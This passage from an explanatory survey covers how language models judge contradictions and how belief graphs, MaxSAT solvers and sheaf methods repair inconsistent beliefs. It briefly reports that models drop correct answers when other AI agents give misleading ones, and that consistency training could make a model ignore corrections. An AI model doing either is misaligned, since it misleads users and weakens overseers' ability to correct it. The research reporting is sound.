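| The Melian Dialogue | 10 of 12 |
| *Brown v. Board of Education* | 14 of 22 |

The Melian Dialogue is Thucydides' account of Athens demanding the surrender of the island of Melos. The best split grouped the Athenian claim that hope is risky with the Melians' claims. It also grouped the Melian warning that aggression would make enemies for Athens with the Athenians' claims. Huntsman sees historical insight in this, since Athens conquered Melos and later lost the war. But a few wrong signs could produce the same split, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

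A statement's speaker is an imperfect guide to which side it supports, because lawyers sometimes concede points. In *Brown*, the case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, the lawyer defending segregation granted that the "separate but equal" doctrine might not be valid. The split put this statement with the other side's case, which seems right. However, the arguments and their outcomes are famous, so the model may have relied on accounts of them in its training data. Huntsman did not compare the individual signs with signs assigned by human judges.

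*Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (Huntsman, 2025) applies the method to records from a simulated network attack. One computer had port 3389 open, which Windows uses for remote access, and the graph led to the conclusion that the computer ran Windows. This is plausible, but it can't be checked against the records, which don't give the operating system because the attacker's attempt to log in failed. In another example, the propositions describe a series of suspicious log entries, and the conclusion is that an attack succeeded. Huntsman describes the examples as "rather simple and artificial". They show that the method can be run from start to finish, but not how often its conclusions are correct.

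### Contradictions in ordinary text

Researchers who study contradiction detection have larger answer keys. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that checks new documents against stored ones, with the small model gpt-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the judge on claims paired with evidence (FEVER), short sentence pairs (SICK), passages from edited documents, and real contradictions between Wikipedia passages:

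| Test | Real conflicts that the judge found | Reported conflicts that were real |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| SICK | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| Edited documents | 78.7% | 95.1% |
| Wikipedia contradictions | 67.4% | not measured |

The judge did worst on contradictions that people had not written for a test. It found 75.2% of the explicit ones in Wikipedia but only 53.6% of those that took some reasoning to detect. In the edited documents, it typically missed contradictions between passages that were identical except for one name or number, because it identified the difference but classified it as immaterial.

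Results for other models vary widely. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models with downloadable weights. Five models trained to follow instructions found no contradictions in chains of statements, and two larger ones found almost none. The paper suggests that they continued the chain instead of looking for a conflict. Models trained to reason did better, but none reached 95% accuracy. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) found the opposite bias in Gemma 3 4B, a small model that rejected ten of 17 coherent statements. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed technical requirements 100 times. It rarely raised false alarms, but its best run found only half of the problems. Some of those problems were not contradictions, so the result is only indirect evidence about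 how well models judge signs.

The answer keys also contain errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that many inference datasets treat the majority opinion of ordinary readers as the correct label, which it calls "entailment by democracy". A model can score well on such data by repeating mistakes that most readers make.

### How small errors add up

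A judge can do well on a benchmark and still produce a useless graph, because a graph requires so many judgments. Suppose that all 435 pairs among 30 propositions are compatible, and that the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a contradiction for each pair. The graph will have about 4.4 false minus edges on average, and the chance of having none is 0.99⁴³⁵, or 1.3%. On the compatibility reading, one minus edge is enough to declare the whole set inconsistent, so the verdict would be wrong almost every time.

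| False alarms per pair | Expected false minus edges | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 65% |
| 1% | 4.4 | 1.3% |
| 12.7% | 55 | practically zero |

The last row uses the false-alarm rate measured for Zahweh and colleagues' judge on SICK, where it reported a conflict in 19 of the 150 neutral pairs, or 12.7%. A judge would have to make no more than about one false alarm per 8,500 pairs to have a 95% chance of avoiding any false minus edges.

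In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because one ambiguous proposition may cause false alarms with many others. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes a graph with none somewhat more likely.

Precision, the share of reported conflicts that are real, also falls when real conflicts are rare. In the SICK test, 43% of the pairs were contradictions. If only five of the 435 pairs in a belief graph were contradictions and the rest were neutral, the same judge would find about 4.7 of the five and report about 54 false ones. Its precision would drop from 95.5% to 8%. A person could review the roughly 59 reported pairs instead of all 435, but a program should not assume that those minus signs are correct.

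*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in real data. Its system searched Wikipedia for contradictions to each of 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44 facts as inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of them. On a separate test set, the system's AUROC was 75.1%, so it scored a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one about three times in four. That figure also reflects failures to find the right passage, so it understates how well the model judges a pair it is given.

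### Relations that nobody checks

Checking fewer pairs reduces false alarms. If only 65 of the 435 pairs are related and the judge rates only those, a 1% false-alarm rate gives a 52% chance of no false minus edges. But a person or program has to choose the 65 pairs, and any conflict in the other 370 will go unnoticed. Zahweh and colleagues' system sent two passages to the judge only if they scored high enough on a measure of similarity in meaning. About 16% of the real Wikipedia contradictions scored too low, and the filter and judge together would have caught 59.5% of the total.

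Under the same-verdict reading, one missing edge can also change the verdicts on other propositions. Suppose a model overlooks the minus edge between a (the living room is hot) and b (the living room and the kitchen are cold). The frustration index of the house graph falls from 2 to 1, so the beliefs look more coherent. Two splits now tie for best, and both put a and b on the same side. Before the mistake, three of the five best splits separated them.

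### Wording and context

Many false alarms occur because the sentences leave out information. Semnani and colleagues found that their systems confused different people or things that share a name, compared facts from different years, and treated rounded numbers as contradictions. The systems also sometimes mistook a difference of opinion for an inconsistency, as in "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round". Splitting a text into short propositions makes some of these mistakes more likely, because the date or name is often in a neighbouring sentence.

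Outside knowledge can mislead a judge too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) examined cases in which models failed to notice that a source text did not support a statement. Most often the statement was true, and the paper attributes the failure to models recognising it from their training and not treating it as a problem. A model judging consistency must avoid the same error, since two propositions can conflict even if one is well known to be true.

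The prompt also affects accuracy. Zahweh and colleagues tried to make the judge stricter with a second prompt, which required a conflict to involve the same entity, period and attribute, and two values that exclude each other. With this prompt, the judge flagged 49% of the neutral pairs in SICK as conflicts. It also found fewer of the real conflicts as passages made more claims. The share it found fell from 86.3% with one claim to 52.0% with six, apparently because the format made it settle on one pair of claims. With the original prompt, the share stayed near 85%. Graph builders therefore have a good reason to split compound propositions before they ask for signs, provided that each part keeps its context.

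In Huntsman's network example, small changes to the propositions had large effects. His first hypotheses were that port 3389 is "often" open on Windows computers and that it is "rarely" open on them, plus the same two claims about other computers. The best split accepted all four, including the contradictions, so he had to require a choice between opposites. When he replaced "often" and "rarely" with "always" and "never", the method accepted that the port is always open on Windows computers and never open on others. He calls both claims "obviously untrue". Stronger words change the meaning, so the graph should change too, but the method accepted false generalisations because they fitted a handful of examples.

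### Repeating the question

To guard against errors, Huntsman uses the median of repeated responses. He argues that the responses are independent samples from the same distribution, so the only statistical concerns are how much they vary and how quickly the median settles. His plots show that medians of small samples usually approach the median of all 15 or 30 graphs quickly, though they must reach it eventually because the last sample contains every graph. A stable median can still be wrong, since it shows only what the model tends to answer.

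Asking a model about the same pair several times reduces some errors and makes others more likely. If the model gives a pair the wrong sign 10% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If it misreads the pair and gives the wrong sign 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Taking the median can therefore remove occasional errors, but not errors that recur across answers, such as those caused by misreading "often" or by a missing date.

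Numerical weights would help if they were lower for the doubtful signs. But in Zahweh and colleagues' tests on FEVER and SICK, every reported conflict had a stated confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, whether or not it was real, so their threshold of 0.40 never changed a verdict. Semnani and colleagues found that o3-mini rarely gave scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Such weights give a solver little information about which edge to break.

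A second check of a different kind looks more promising. *LegalWiz* (2025) looked for contradictions within legal documents. A standard inference model found 81.6% of them, but only 37.3% of its reports were correct. When a language model reviewed the candidates, the combined system reached 92.0% accuracy.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for finding conflicting rules in the documents that describe how AI models should behave. Simpler methods often reported two rules as inconsistent because they missed a nearby exception. The new method requires the model to describe a specific case in which the rules collide, argue that nobody could satisfy both, and explain why the surrounding text does not resolve the conflict. This reduced false reports and cut the cost of each confirmed inconsistency from $15.82 to $11.12. At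 that price, a graph builder could afford to verify the few minus edges that a verdict depends on, though probably not all 435 pairs.

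## What have belief graphs shown about language models?

In the studies described so far, language models mostly judged sentences that someone else had written. Researchers have also asked models what they themselves accept, linked the answers in a graph, and used a solver to remove contradictions. Four systems published between 2021 and 2023 established this method. The first three made models' answers more accurate. The fourth used the most detailed graphs and made the answers more consistent, but hardly more accurate.

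### BeliefBank: rules written in advance

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model called Macaw thousands of yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants. Each point in their graph is a simple sentence, such as "a poodle is a dog". The links come from 2,612 general rules in which X stands for an animal or plant. They selected the implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", by hand from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. For the exclusions, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", they assumed that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy do not overlap.

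Each of these rules relates two sentences, so it can be drawn as an edge in a graph. If the signs mark whether two sentences are compatible, an exclusion is a minus edge. An implication needs an arrow, because a plus sign doesn't show its direction.

To measure consistency, Kassner and colleagues count how often the model's answers break the rules. A rule applies if the model accepts its condition, and the model violates the rule if it accepts the condition but not the conclusion. Consistency is 1 minus the number of violated rules divided by the number that apply. Suppose a model accepts that a poodle is a dog, is a mammal, has a tail and has a backbone, but denies that it can bark and that it is a bird:

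| Rule | Applies? | Violated? |
|---|---|---|
| If X is a dog, X is a mammal | yes | no |
| If X is a dog, X has a tail | yes | no |
| If X is a mammal, X has a backbone | yes | no |
| If X is a dog, X can bark | yes | yes |
| If X is a bird, X has wings | no | no |

Four rules apply and the model violates one, so its consistency is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If the rules are correct, beliefs that violate even one of them cannot all be true, so even a score of 99% means the beliefs are jointly inconsistent. A model can also avoid violations by denying everything, because then none of these rules applies. To discourage this, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the opposite direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or ...".

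A solver then changes some answers to fit the rules better, while trying to keep those in which the model was most confident. For example, Macaw had answered "yes" to both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". Rejecting the first would have clashed with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver correctly rejected the second. Overall, consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 on the F1 scale, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true statements it accepts.

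Part of the gain in accuracy came from how the test was labelled. Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and inferred the other labels from the same kinds of rules that the solver enforces, so an answer that fits the rules is more likely to count as correct. The method also suited Macaw's errors, because exclusion rules are good at catching mistaken "yes" answers. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true (one of the false ones was "a poodle is a bathroom"). The solver also made new mistakes. It changed "a rat is not a cat" to "a rat is a cat" because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules together outweighed a strong one.

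### ConCoRD: a second model finds the links

Few subjects have a ready-made list of rules, so Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, used a natural language inference model instead. Their system, ConCoRD, turns each candidate answer into a statement, and the inference model labels ordered pairs of statements as entailment, contradiction, equivalence or none of these.

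In an illustration of ConCoRD, a model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The inference model detects a contradiction between the two statements, and the solver changes the second answer to Kabul, the model's next choice. ConCoRD requires exactly one answer to each question, but otherwise it only checks pairs of statements. It would therefore miss a conflict like the earlier one about the train, in which any two of the three beliefs are compatible.

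On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the large version of Macaw from 83.1 to 91.4, and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the solver the hand-written rules instead, F1 reached only 86.2. They suggest that estimating the links and filtering out doubtful ones may work better than following rules rigidly.

They also tested each kind of link by itself. The large version of Macaw had an F1 of 89.2 with contradictions alone and 82.7 with entailments alone, the latter slightly worse than with no repair. A bigger version did better with entailments (91.7) than with contradictions (86.5), so neither kind of link was consistently more useful.

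ConCoRD also improved accuracy on questions about pictures, from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. People had checked this test set, so these gains are better evidence than the gain on BeliefBank that repair can correct errors.

### Maieutic prompting: reasons for both answers

The experimenters chose the questions in BeliefBank and ConCoRD, but in *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 produce further statements itself. Given a claim such as "war cannot have a tie", GPT-3 wrote explanations of why the claim is true and others of why it is false. It then did the same for the explanations, which produced a tree of up to 18 statements below the original claim.

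GPT-3's answers were often unreliable. For example, it accepted both "one is a number that comes before zero" and "one is a number that comes after zero". Jung and colleagues therefore checked whether it gave opposite answers for each explanation and its negation. If it did, they stopped extending that branch. They discarded branches that still ended in a statement that failed this check after two levels.

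An inference model then compared every pair of statements in the tree, and a solver labeled each statement true or false to best fit the links and GPT-3's own verdicts on the reliable statements. As in ConCoRD, each link joined only two statements. Jung and colleagues measured whether the final answers were correct and did not report a consistency rate. On three sets of common-sense questions and factual claims, accuracy was 14 to 25 points higher than when GPT-3 answered directly. On one of them, Com2Sense, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.5%. It still reached 65.6% without the inference model, which means much of the gain came from GPT-3's own explanations.

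However, accepted explanations can look sound even when the answer is wrong. Human reviewers examined 50 questions that the system had answered incorrectly and judged 42% of the sets of accepted explanations to be entirely factual. Many of these questions had no clear-cut answer.

### REFLEX: the model supplies the rules

In 2023 Kassner and colleagues combined these ideas in a system called REFLEX, which builds a graph for each multiple-choice question in five steps:

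1. Turn each answer option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. Ask the model for premises that would together imply the statement.
3. Ask whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the statement, and record the model's confidence.
4. Add the negation of the statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true.
5. Repeat the process for the premises and the negation, up to a depth of five.

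This is backward chaining, which starts with a possible conclusion and works back to reasons for it. The resulting graphs have more than 350 points per question on average.

The "exactly one" links are minus edges on the same-verdict reading, which is correct here because a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. For the answer options, REFLEX has a strict rule that at least one must be true and a weaker rule against accepting any two. This avoids the problem with the three rival capitals, where judging all three correctly meant rejecting two of them and so violating the minus edge between those two.

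An edge in a signed graph connects only two statements, so it can't represent a rule with several premises. In one example, the model accepted that heating ice will melt it and that melting will result in a puddle. It also accepted that these two premises imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it rejected that conclusion. Given the rule, the model's verdicts on the three statements conflict only when taken together, so a signed graph would miss the conflict. REFLEX can detect it because it represents each rule as an extra point connected to every statement in the rule.

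To repair the graph, REFLEX looks for the cheapest combination of changed beliefs and broken rules. Changing a belief costs more if the model was confident in it, and breaking a rule costs more if the model was confident in the rule. In the ice example, the model had also rejected "heating ice will not leave a puddle", which violated an "exactly one" link. Suppose that changing its verdict on "will leave a puddle" costs 0.3, on "will not leave a puddle" 0.4, and on "melting will result in a puddle" 0.8, while breaking the implication costs 0.9 and breaking the "exactly one" link costs 1.0 (these numbers are invented):

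| Repair | Changed beliefs | Broken rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Accept "will leave a puddle" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Accept "will not leave a puddle" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Accept "will not leave a puddle" and reject "melting will result in a puddle" | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The solver also chose the second option in the real case, which gave the correct answer. Sometimes the repair with the lowest penalty breaks a rule, and REFLEX then deletes that rule. The final beliefs therefore satisfy every remaining rule, but a deleted rule may have been a good one.

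### More consistent, but hardly more accurate

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions with Entailer, a model with 11 billion parameters. They used the same measure of consistency as before, except that a rule with several premises applies only if the model accepts all of them.

| Question set | Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
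|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

On EntailmentBank, the model's answers violated about one in eight applicable rules before repair and about one in 26 after. But the change in accuracy amounted to about two more correct answers on the first set, five more on the second, and two fewer on the third.

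The rise in consistency is expected because the solver optimizes for the same rules that Kassner and colleagues use to measure consistency. The scores before repair are more informative about the model, but they depend on whether the rules are valid. One of the model's rules was that if some animals catch their prey with trickery and a spider is an animal, then spiders catch their prey with trickery. A person could accept both premises and reject the conclusion without making a logical mistake, but the measure would count this as a violation.

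Accuracy did not rise with consistency, because a contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one. REFLEX relies on the model's confidence to decide, so a confident error can override a correct belief. For example, the model had high confidence in two false beliefs, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the model's correct answer that river deltas cannot always provide fresh water.

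The source of the rules probably matters too. BeliefBank's rules and ConCoRD's inference model gave the solver information that the original model did not necessarily have, whereas REFLEX got its rules from the model under test. The source of the rules can't be the whole explanation, because Jung and colleagues improved GPT-3's accuracy even without an inference model. But their baseline was GPT-3's direct answers, which were close to chance on some of the questions. Entailer started with an accuracy of 74% to 80%, so REFLEX had fewer errors to correct.

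Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 questions that REFLEX answered incorrectly. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked an important rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung, because the graph had no rule that a person with two lungs can survive without one. In about another 30%, the model had false beliefs that the solver failed to correct. Bad rules, ambiguous statements and questions with more than one valid answer each accounted for about 10%. One ambiguous statement was about whether glaciers could "always" provide fresh water. The model interpreted "always" literally and rejected the intended answer because glaciers will not always exist.

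Another experiment tested which rules contributed most to consistency. Kassner and colleagues hid one type of rule at a time from the solver and then measured consistency against the full set:

| Rules available to the solver | Consistency |
|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 87.5% |
| All | 96.1% |
| All except rules from premises to conclusions | 93.8% |
| All except "exactly one" links between a statement and its negation | 90.4% |
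| All except rules about the answer options | 95.8% |

Hiding the "exactly one" links hurt performance the most. Much of the improvement therefore came from a simple repair, which stops the model from judging a statement and its negation both true or both false. The table shows results on the questions Kassner and colleagues used to tune the system. Accuracy on those questions rose 3.2 points, from 78.6% to 81.8%, but most of that gain disappeared on the test questions.

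Kassner and colleagues say REFLEX also lets users trace each answer back to the beliefs that support it. The explanation is faithful to the system as a whole because the solver uses those beliefs to choose the answer. The researchers had not yet tested whether users find such explanations helpful.

### Training a model to be consistent

Since 2023, researchers have also tested and trained models directly. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' verdicts follow the logic of "not", "and" and "or". For example, a model that accepts two claims should also accept the claim that joins them with "and". This rule involves three verdicts, so a single edge, which links only two beliefs, can't represent it. The models often failed such tests, and further training improved their consistency.

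But logical consistency is not enough for good fact-checking. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that a conclusion can follow from true premises and still mislead, because people often infer more than a statement logically implies. If every guest has left, "some of the guests have left" is true, but most readers would take it to mean that others are still there.

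In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained models to satisfy rules, so that no solver is needed afterwards. Their method calculates the probability that the model's answers satisfy a rule and trains the model to increase it. For the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", a model might give "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.6. If the two answers are treated as independent, the probability of violating the rule is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the probability of satisfying it is 0.64. The training penalty is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

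The model can reduce this penalty by becoming more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers. Calanzone and colleagues therefore usually combine each rule with a known fact, such as "a daffodil is a flower". They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on different kinds of rules and tested it on BeliefBank:

| Training | F1 on facts | Implications respected | Opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation |
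|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 45% | 34% |
| Implications | 98 | 99% | 1% |
| Negation | 22 | 14% | 48% |
| Both | 75 | 76% | 82% |

After training on implications alone, the model followed 99% of the applicable implications, but it gave a statement and its negation the same truth value 99% of the time. A high consistency score therefore shows only that a model satisfies the kinds of rule tested. Training on both implications and negations gave the best overall result, although scores on facts and implications were lower than after training on implications alone.

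A separate experiment with Macaw shows that a model can also score fairly well on consistency even when its answers are very inaccurate. After ordinary training on a small set of mostly false statements, Macaw rejected almost everything, with an F1 of 3 and a consistency of 72%.

The benefits of training carried over only partly to new subjects. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on six broad classes, including mammals and cars, and tested it on narrower classes within them. After training, its answers respected 80% of the implications, up from 63%, and it gave opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation 42% of the time, up from 26%. But its answers respected only 59% of the implications' contrapositives, down from 84%. For example, if being a dog implies being a mammal, the contrapositive is that not being a mammal implies not being a dog.

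### Do related beliefs make an answer more stable?

A model can give the same answer every time and still change it under slight pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as several other AI agents giving the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

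Xu and colleagues asked whether a model's answers are more stable when it also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 target facts, they collected an average of about eight neighbouring facts, including prerequisites, implications and facts on the same theme. They scored each target by multiplying how often the model gets it right by the geometric mean of how often it gets each neighbour right. If the model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is (1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/4), or about 0.77.

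Facts with high scores were more stable. When other agents gave misleading answers or information, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the top 35% of facts and by 28.8% on the bottom 35%. The other three models showed a similar gap. The gap was not reliably smaller in larger Qwen2.5 models.

This score, which Xu and colleagues call neighbour-consistency belief, measures correct knowledge rather than logical consistency. A model with a coherent but false set of beliefs about a mathematician's career would score zero. No signed edges connect the neighbours, and two of them can be unrelated. The result shows that facts surrounded by other correct answers tend to be more stable, but it doesn't show that removing contradictions would make answers more stable.

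Changing an answer can also be reasonable, as when someone defers to six people who agree on an unfamiliar name. A change is more worrying when the context never contradicts the original answer. In some of Xu and colleagues' tests, the context contained only true statements about another person, and these could still lead models to give that person's name.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep its answers the same when they added related or irrelevant text. On newly learned facts, its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative training method. If the learned answer is wrong, this kind of training could make the model ignore a correction.

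### What is the graph a graph of?

All these methods treat a model's answers as its beliefs, but the answers depend on how researchers ask. BeliefBank and ConCoRD both started with the large version of Macaw and used almost the same facts. Before any repair, Macaw's F1 was 69.3 in BeliefBank and 83.1 in ConCoRD. The wording of the questions is a likely reason. The 13.8-point difference is larger than the 8.3 points ConCoRD gained by repairing the answers.

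Context can change a belief as well. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but it correctly answered that they don't when the question began with a reminder that swallows are not fish. With such reminders, Kassner and colleagues raised BeliefBank's F1 from 69.3 to 79.5 without a solver. But a false reminder can cause new errors. When Macaw was given its own earlier mistake, "a poodle is not a mammal", it no longer answered that a poodle is a dog. Because earlier answers can be used as reminders, the order of the questions can change the graph.

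Repair may also leave the model unchanged. In REFLEX, the solver changes the labels on the graph but not the model's weights. If we ask the model directly, its answer will still be that spiders give live birth. Kassner and colleagues claim only that the overall system, the model plus the solver, has become more consistent. They suggest feeding the corrections back into the model as future work.

Calanzone and colleagues change the model itself but still work with the probabilities of its answers. *VAL-Bench* (2025) points out that researchers cannot yet measure logical relations such as contradiction or consequence within a network's internal representations. They therefore cannot directly apply formal theories of how to revise beliefs consistently.

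Current models would probably do much better on these tests. Macaw, GPT-3 and Llama 2 are old by late 2026 standards, and Qwen3-30B was a mid-sized model when it came out in 2025. A current frontier model is unlikely to accept that a poodle is a bathroom, so these percentages are a poor guide to its consistency. But it could still give different answers in different contexts, and researchers would still have to choose which beliefs to ask about.

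That choice determines which conflicts can appear. Each BeliefBank rule concerns a single animal or plant, so the graph cannot show a conflict between a model's beliefs about poodles and its beliefs about wolves. REFLEX can miss a conflict if the model never mentions the relevant premise, as happened with the lungs. It also builds a separate graph for each question, so it might accept a statement in one graph and reject it in another, and the model's answers could then be inconsistent with each other even if each graph is consistent.

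## How are conflicts among three or more beliefs found and repaired?

REFLEX could record conflicts among three or more beliefs because it gave each rule a point of its own. Computer scientists have several more general ways of doing the same thing. Consider three beliefs about a dinner:

- Everyone who ate the soup felt ill.
- Dana ate the soup.
- Dana did not feel ill.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot.

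### Hyperedges, factor graphs and clauses

A hyperedge is an edge that can join any number of points. One hyperedge joining the three beliefs, marked "not all true", records the conflict that three positive edges between pairs of them do not.

A factor graph can express more kinds of constraint. It has points for propositions and points for constraints, called factors, and a line connects each factor to every proposition it concerns. Each factor has a table that scores every combination of verdicts on those propositions. For the dinner, the table has eight rows, and only "accept all three" gets a penalty. A different table could require exactly one of three propositions to be true, which no set of plus and minus signs could do for the three rival capitals.

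Most solvers take constraints as clauses. A clause joins propositions or their negations with "or", and it rules out exactly one combination of verdicts. If g, s and n stand for the three dinner beliefs in order, the clause that rules out accepting all three is "not g, or not s, or not n". A minus edge on the compatibility reading is a clause with two parts, and an edge on the same-verdict reading is a pair of such clauses. A signed graph can therefore express only constraints whose clauses have two parts.

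In weighted MaxSAT, each clause has a weight, and the solver searches for the verdicts that maximize the total weight of the satisfied clauses. Some clauses can be "hard", meaning the solver must satisfy them no matter how much weight it loses on the others.

### Solving the dinner by hand

Suppose we trust the general claim about the soup with weight 5, "Dana ate the soup" with weight 4, and "Dana did not feel ill" with weight 6. Each belief becomes a one-part clause with its weight, and the conflict becomes a hard clause. The total weight is 15, but the hard clause forbids accepting everything:

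| Rejected belief | Weight satisfied |
|---|---|
| Everyone who ate the soup felt ill | 10 |
| Dana ate the soup | 11 |
| Dana did not feel ill | 9 |

Rejecting two or three beliefs always satisfies less than rejecting only the one whose rejection loses the least, so the best answer is that Dana did not eat the soup.

Now suppose that a second guest, Eli, also ate the soup and did not feel ill, with the same weights of 4 and 6. This adds a second hard clause, which shares the general claim with the first. Rejecting the general claim resolves both conflicts and gives up a weight of 5, while keeping it would give up at least 8. The best answer is now to reject the general claim and accept that Dana ate the soup. A method that resolved Dana's conflict before looking at Eli's would have wrongly rejected the claim that Dana ate the soup.

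MaxSAT is NP-hard, although Huntsman and colleagues say it can be approximated especially efficiently when the clauses are short. For small belief sets, finding out which hyperedges to draw is harder than solving MaxSAT, because even 30 claims contain 4,060 groups of three and 27,405 groups of four to check.

If someone can translate the claims into logic, a solver can find the conflicts. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a model that answers a series of questions about one case file. The system records what the answers commit the model to, checks whether those commitments can all be true together, and makes a minimal repair when they cannot. Claims in ordinary prose are harder to translate, so other researchers have a language model judge groups of claims.

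### Rating triples and larger groups

Huntsman and Thomas propose extending their ratings of ordered pairs to larger groups. For each triple of related claims, a model would rate the second and third given the first, and then the third given the first two. As with pairs, each rating would become the weight of an implication. The process could continue to groups of four or more, as far as the budget allowed.

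The number of ratings needed rises quickly with group size. A group of three allows six ratings, since any one claim can be judged against the other two, and any two against the remaining one. If all 30 claims in a list were related to each other, the triples alone would need 24,360 ratings. Huntsman and Thomas reduce this number by considering only groups in which every claim is related to every other.

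But that restriction can hide the conflicts the method is meant to find. In the earlier example of the train, "not at 8" and "not at 9" mention different times. A graph builder who links only claims about the same time would draw no edge between them, so the model would never rate the three beliefs as a group. The ten claims about voters in a circle have the same problem, because most pairs of them have no voter in common.

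Converting beliefs into the clauses that solvers need can also distort their weights. For example, if "if a, then b and c" has a weight of 6, the usual translation gives two clauses, "not a, or b" and "not a, or c". If each clause gets a weight of 3, the penalty when only c fails is 3 instead of 6. If each gets a weight of 6, the penalty when both fail is 12. Huntsman and Thomas say that the fix is a specialised conversion, but they know of no public program that does it. If the solver accepts hard clauses, an easier fix is to add a new proposition r, "this rule holds", with a weight of 6, and make both clauses hard but conditional on r. The penalty for breaking the rule in any way is then exactly 6.

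### Gluing local views together

Huntsman and colleagues had earlier suggested a more abstract approach based on sheaves, which are mathematical structures that describe how local information fits together into a whole. They compare a sheaf to several copies of a picture, each cut up differently. We can glue fragments into a complete picture only if they match wherever they overlap. For beliefs, a fragment is a set of verdicts on a few propositions that satisfies the constraints on them, and a complete picture is a set of verdicts on everything.

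When fragments cannot be glued into a complete picture, sheaf theory can describe what prevents it. It also provides a "consistency radius", which measures how badly the fragments disagree. A small radius may be due to noise in a judge's ratings, while a large one indicates a conflict that no adjustment will remove. The approach is attractive mainly because it tolerates small errors, given how much model ratings vary.

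This method has drawbacks similar to those of the others. Someone must decide which groups of claims to compare, and Huntsman and colleagues warn that the check becomes infeasible if too many groups are heavily connected. If there are too few connections, there is little to learn from the overlaps. Counting all the complete pictures is even harder than deciding whether there is one.

The experiments by Huntsman and colleagues tested only the ratings of pairs. One experiment used three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT 4 sometimes gave the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the earth is flat" a middling rating, such as 5 out of 10, and the researchers conclude that the hidden inconsistency is detectable. But the pair would be the same if the third claim were "the earth has a red sky", and then all three could be true, so a judge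 has to see the three claims together to detect the conflict.

### Finding a conflict by halving the list

Asking about whole groups is affordable if each answer helps to choose the next group. QuickXplain, an algorithm that Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, devised for constraint-solving software, finds a minimal inconsistent set in this way. Here is the dinner conflict inside a list of six claims:

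1. The dinner was on a Friday.
2. Everyone who ate the soup felt ill.
3. The soup contained mushrooms.
4. Dana ate the soup.
5. Twelve people came.
6. Dana did not feel ill.

Cutting the list in half and checking each half separately would find nothing, because claims 1–3 are consistent and so are claims 4–6. QuickXplain avoids this trap by shrinking one half while keeping the other in view as background. With a judge that makes no mistakes, the search goes like this:

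| Claims shown to the judge | Consistent? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | no | there is a conflict |
| 4, 5, 6 | yes | it needs something from 1–3 |
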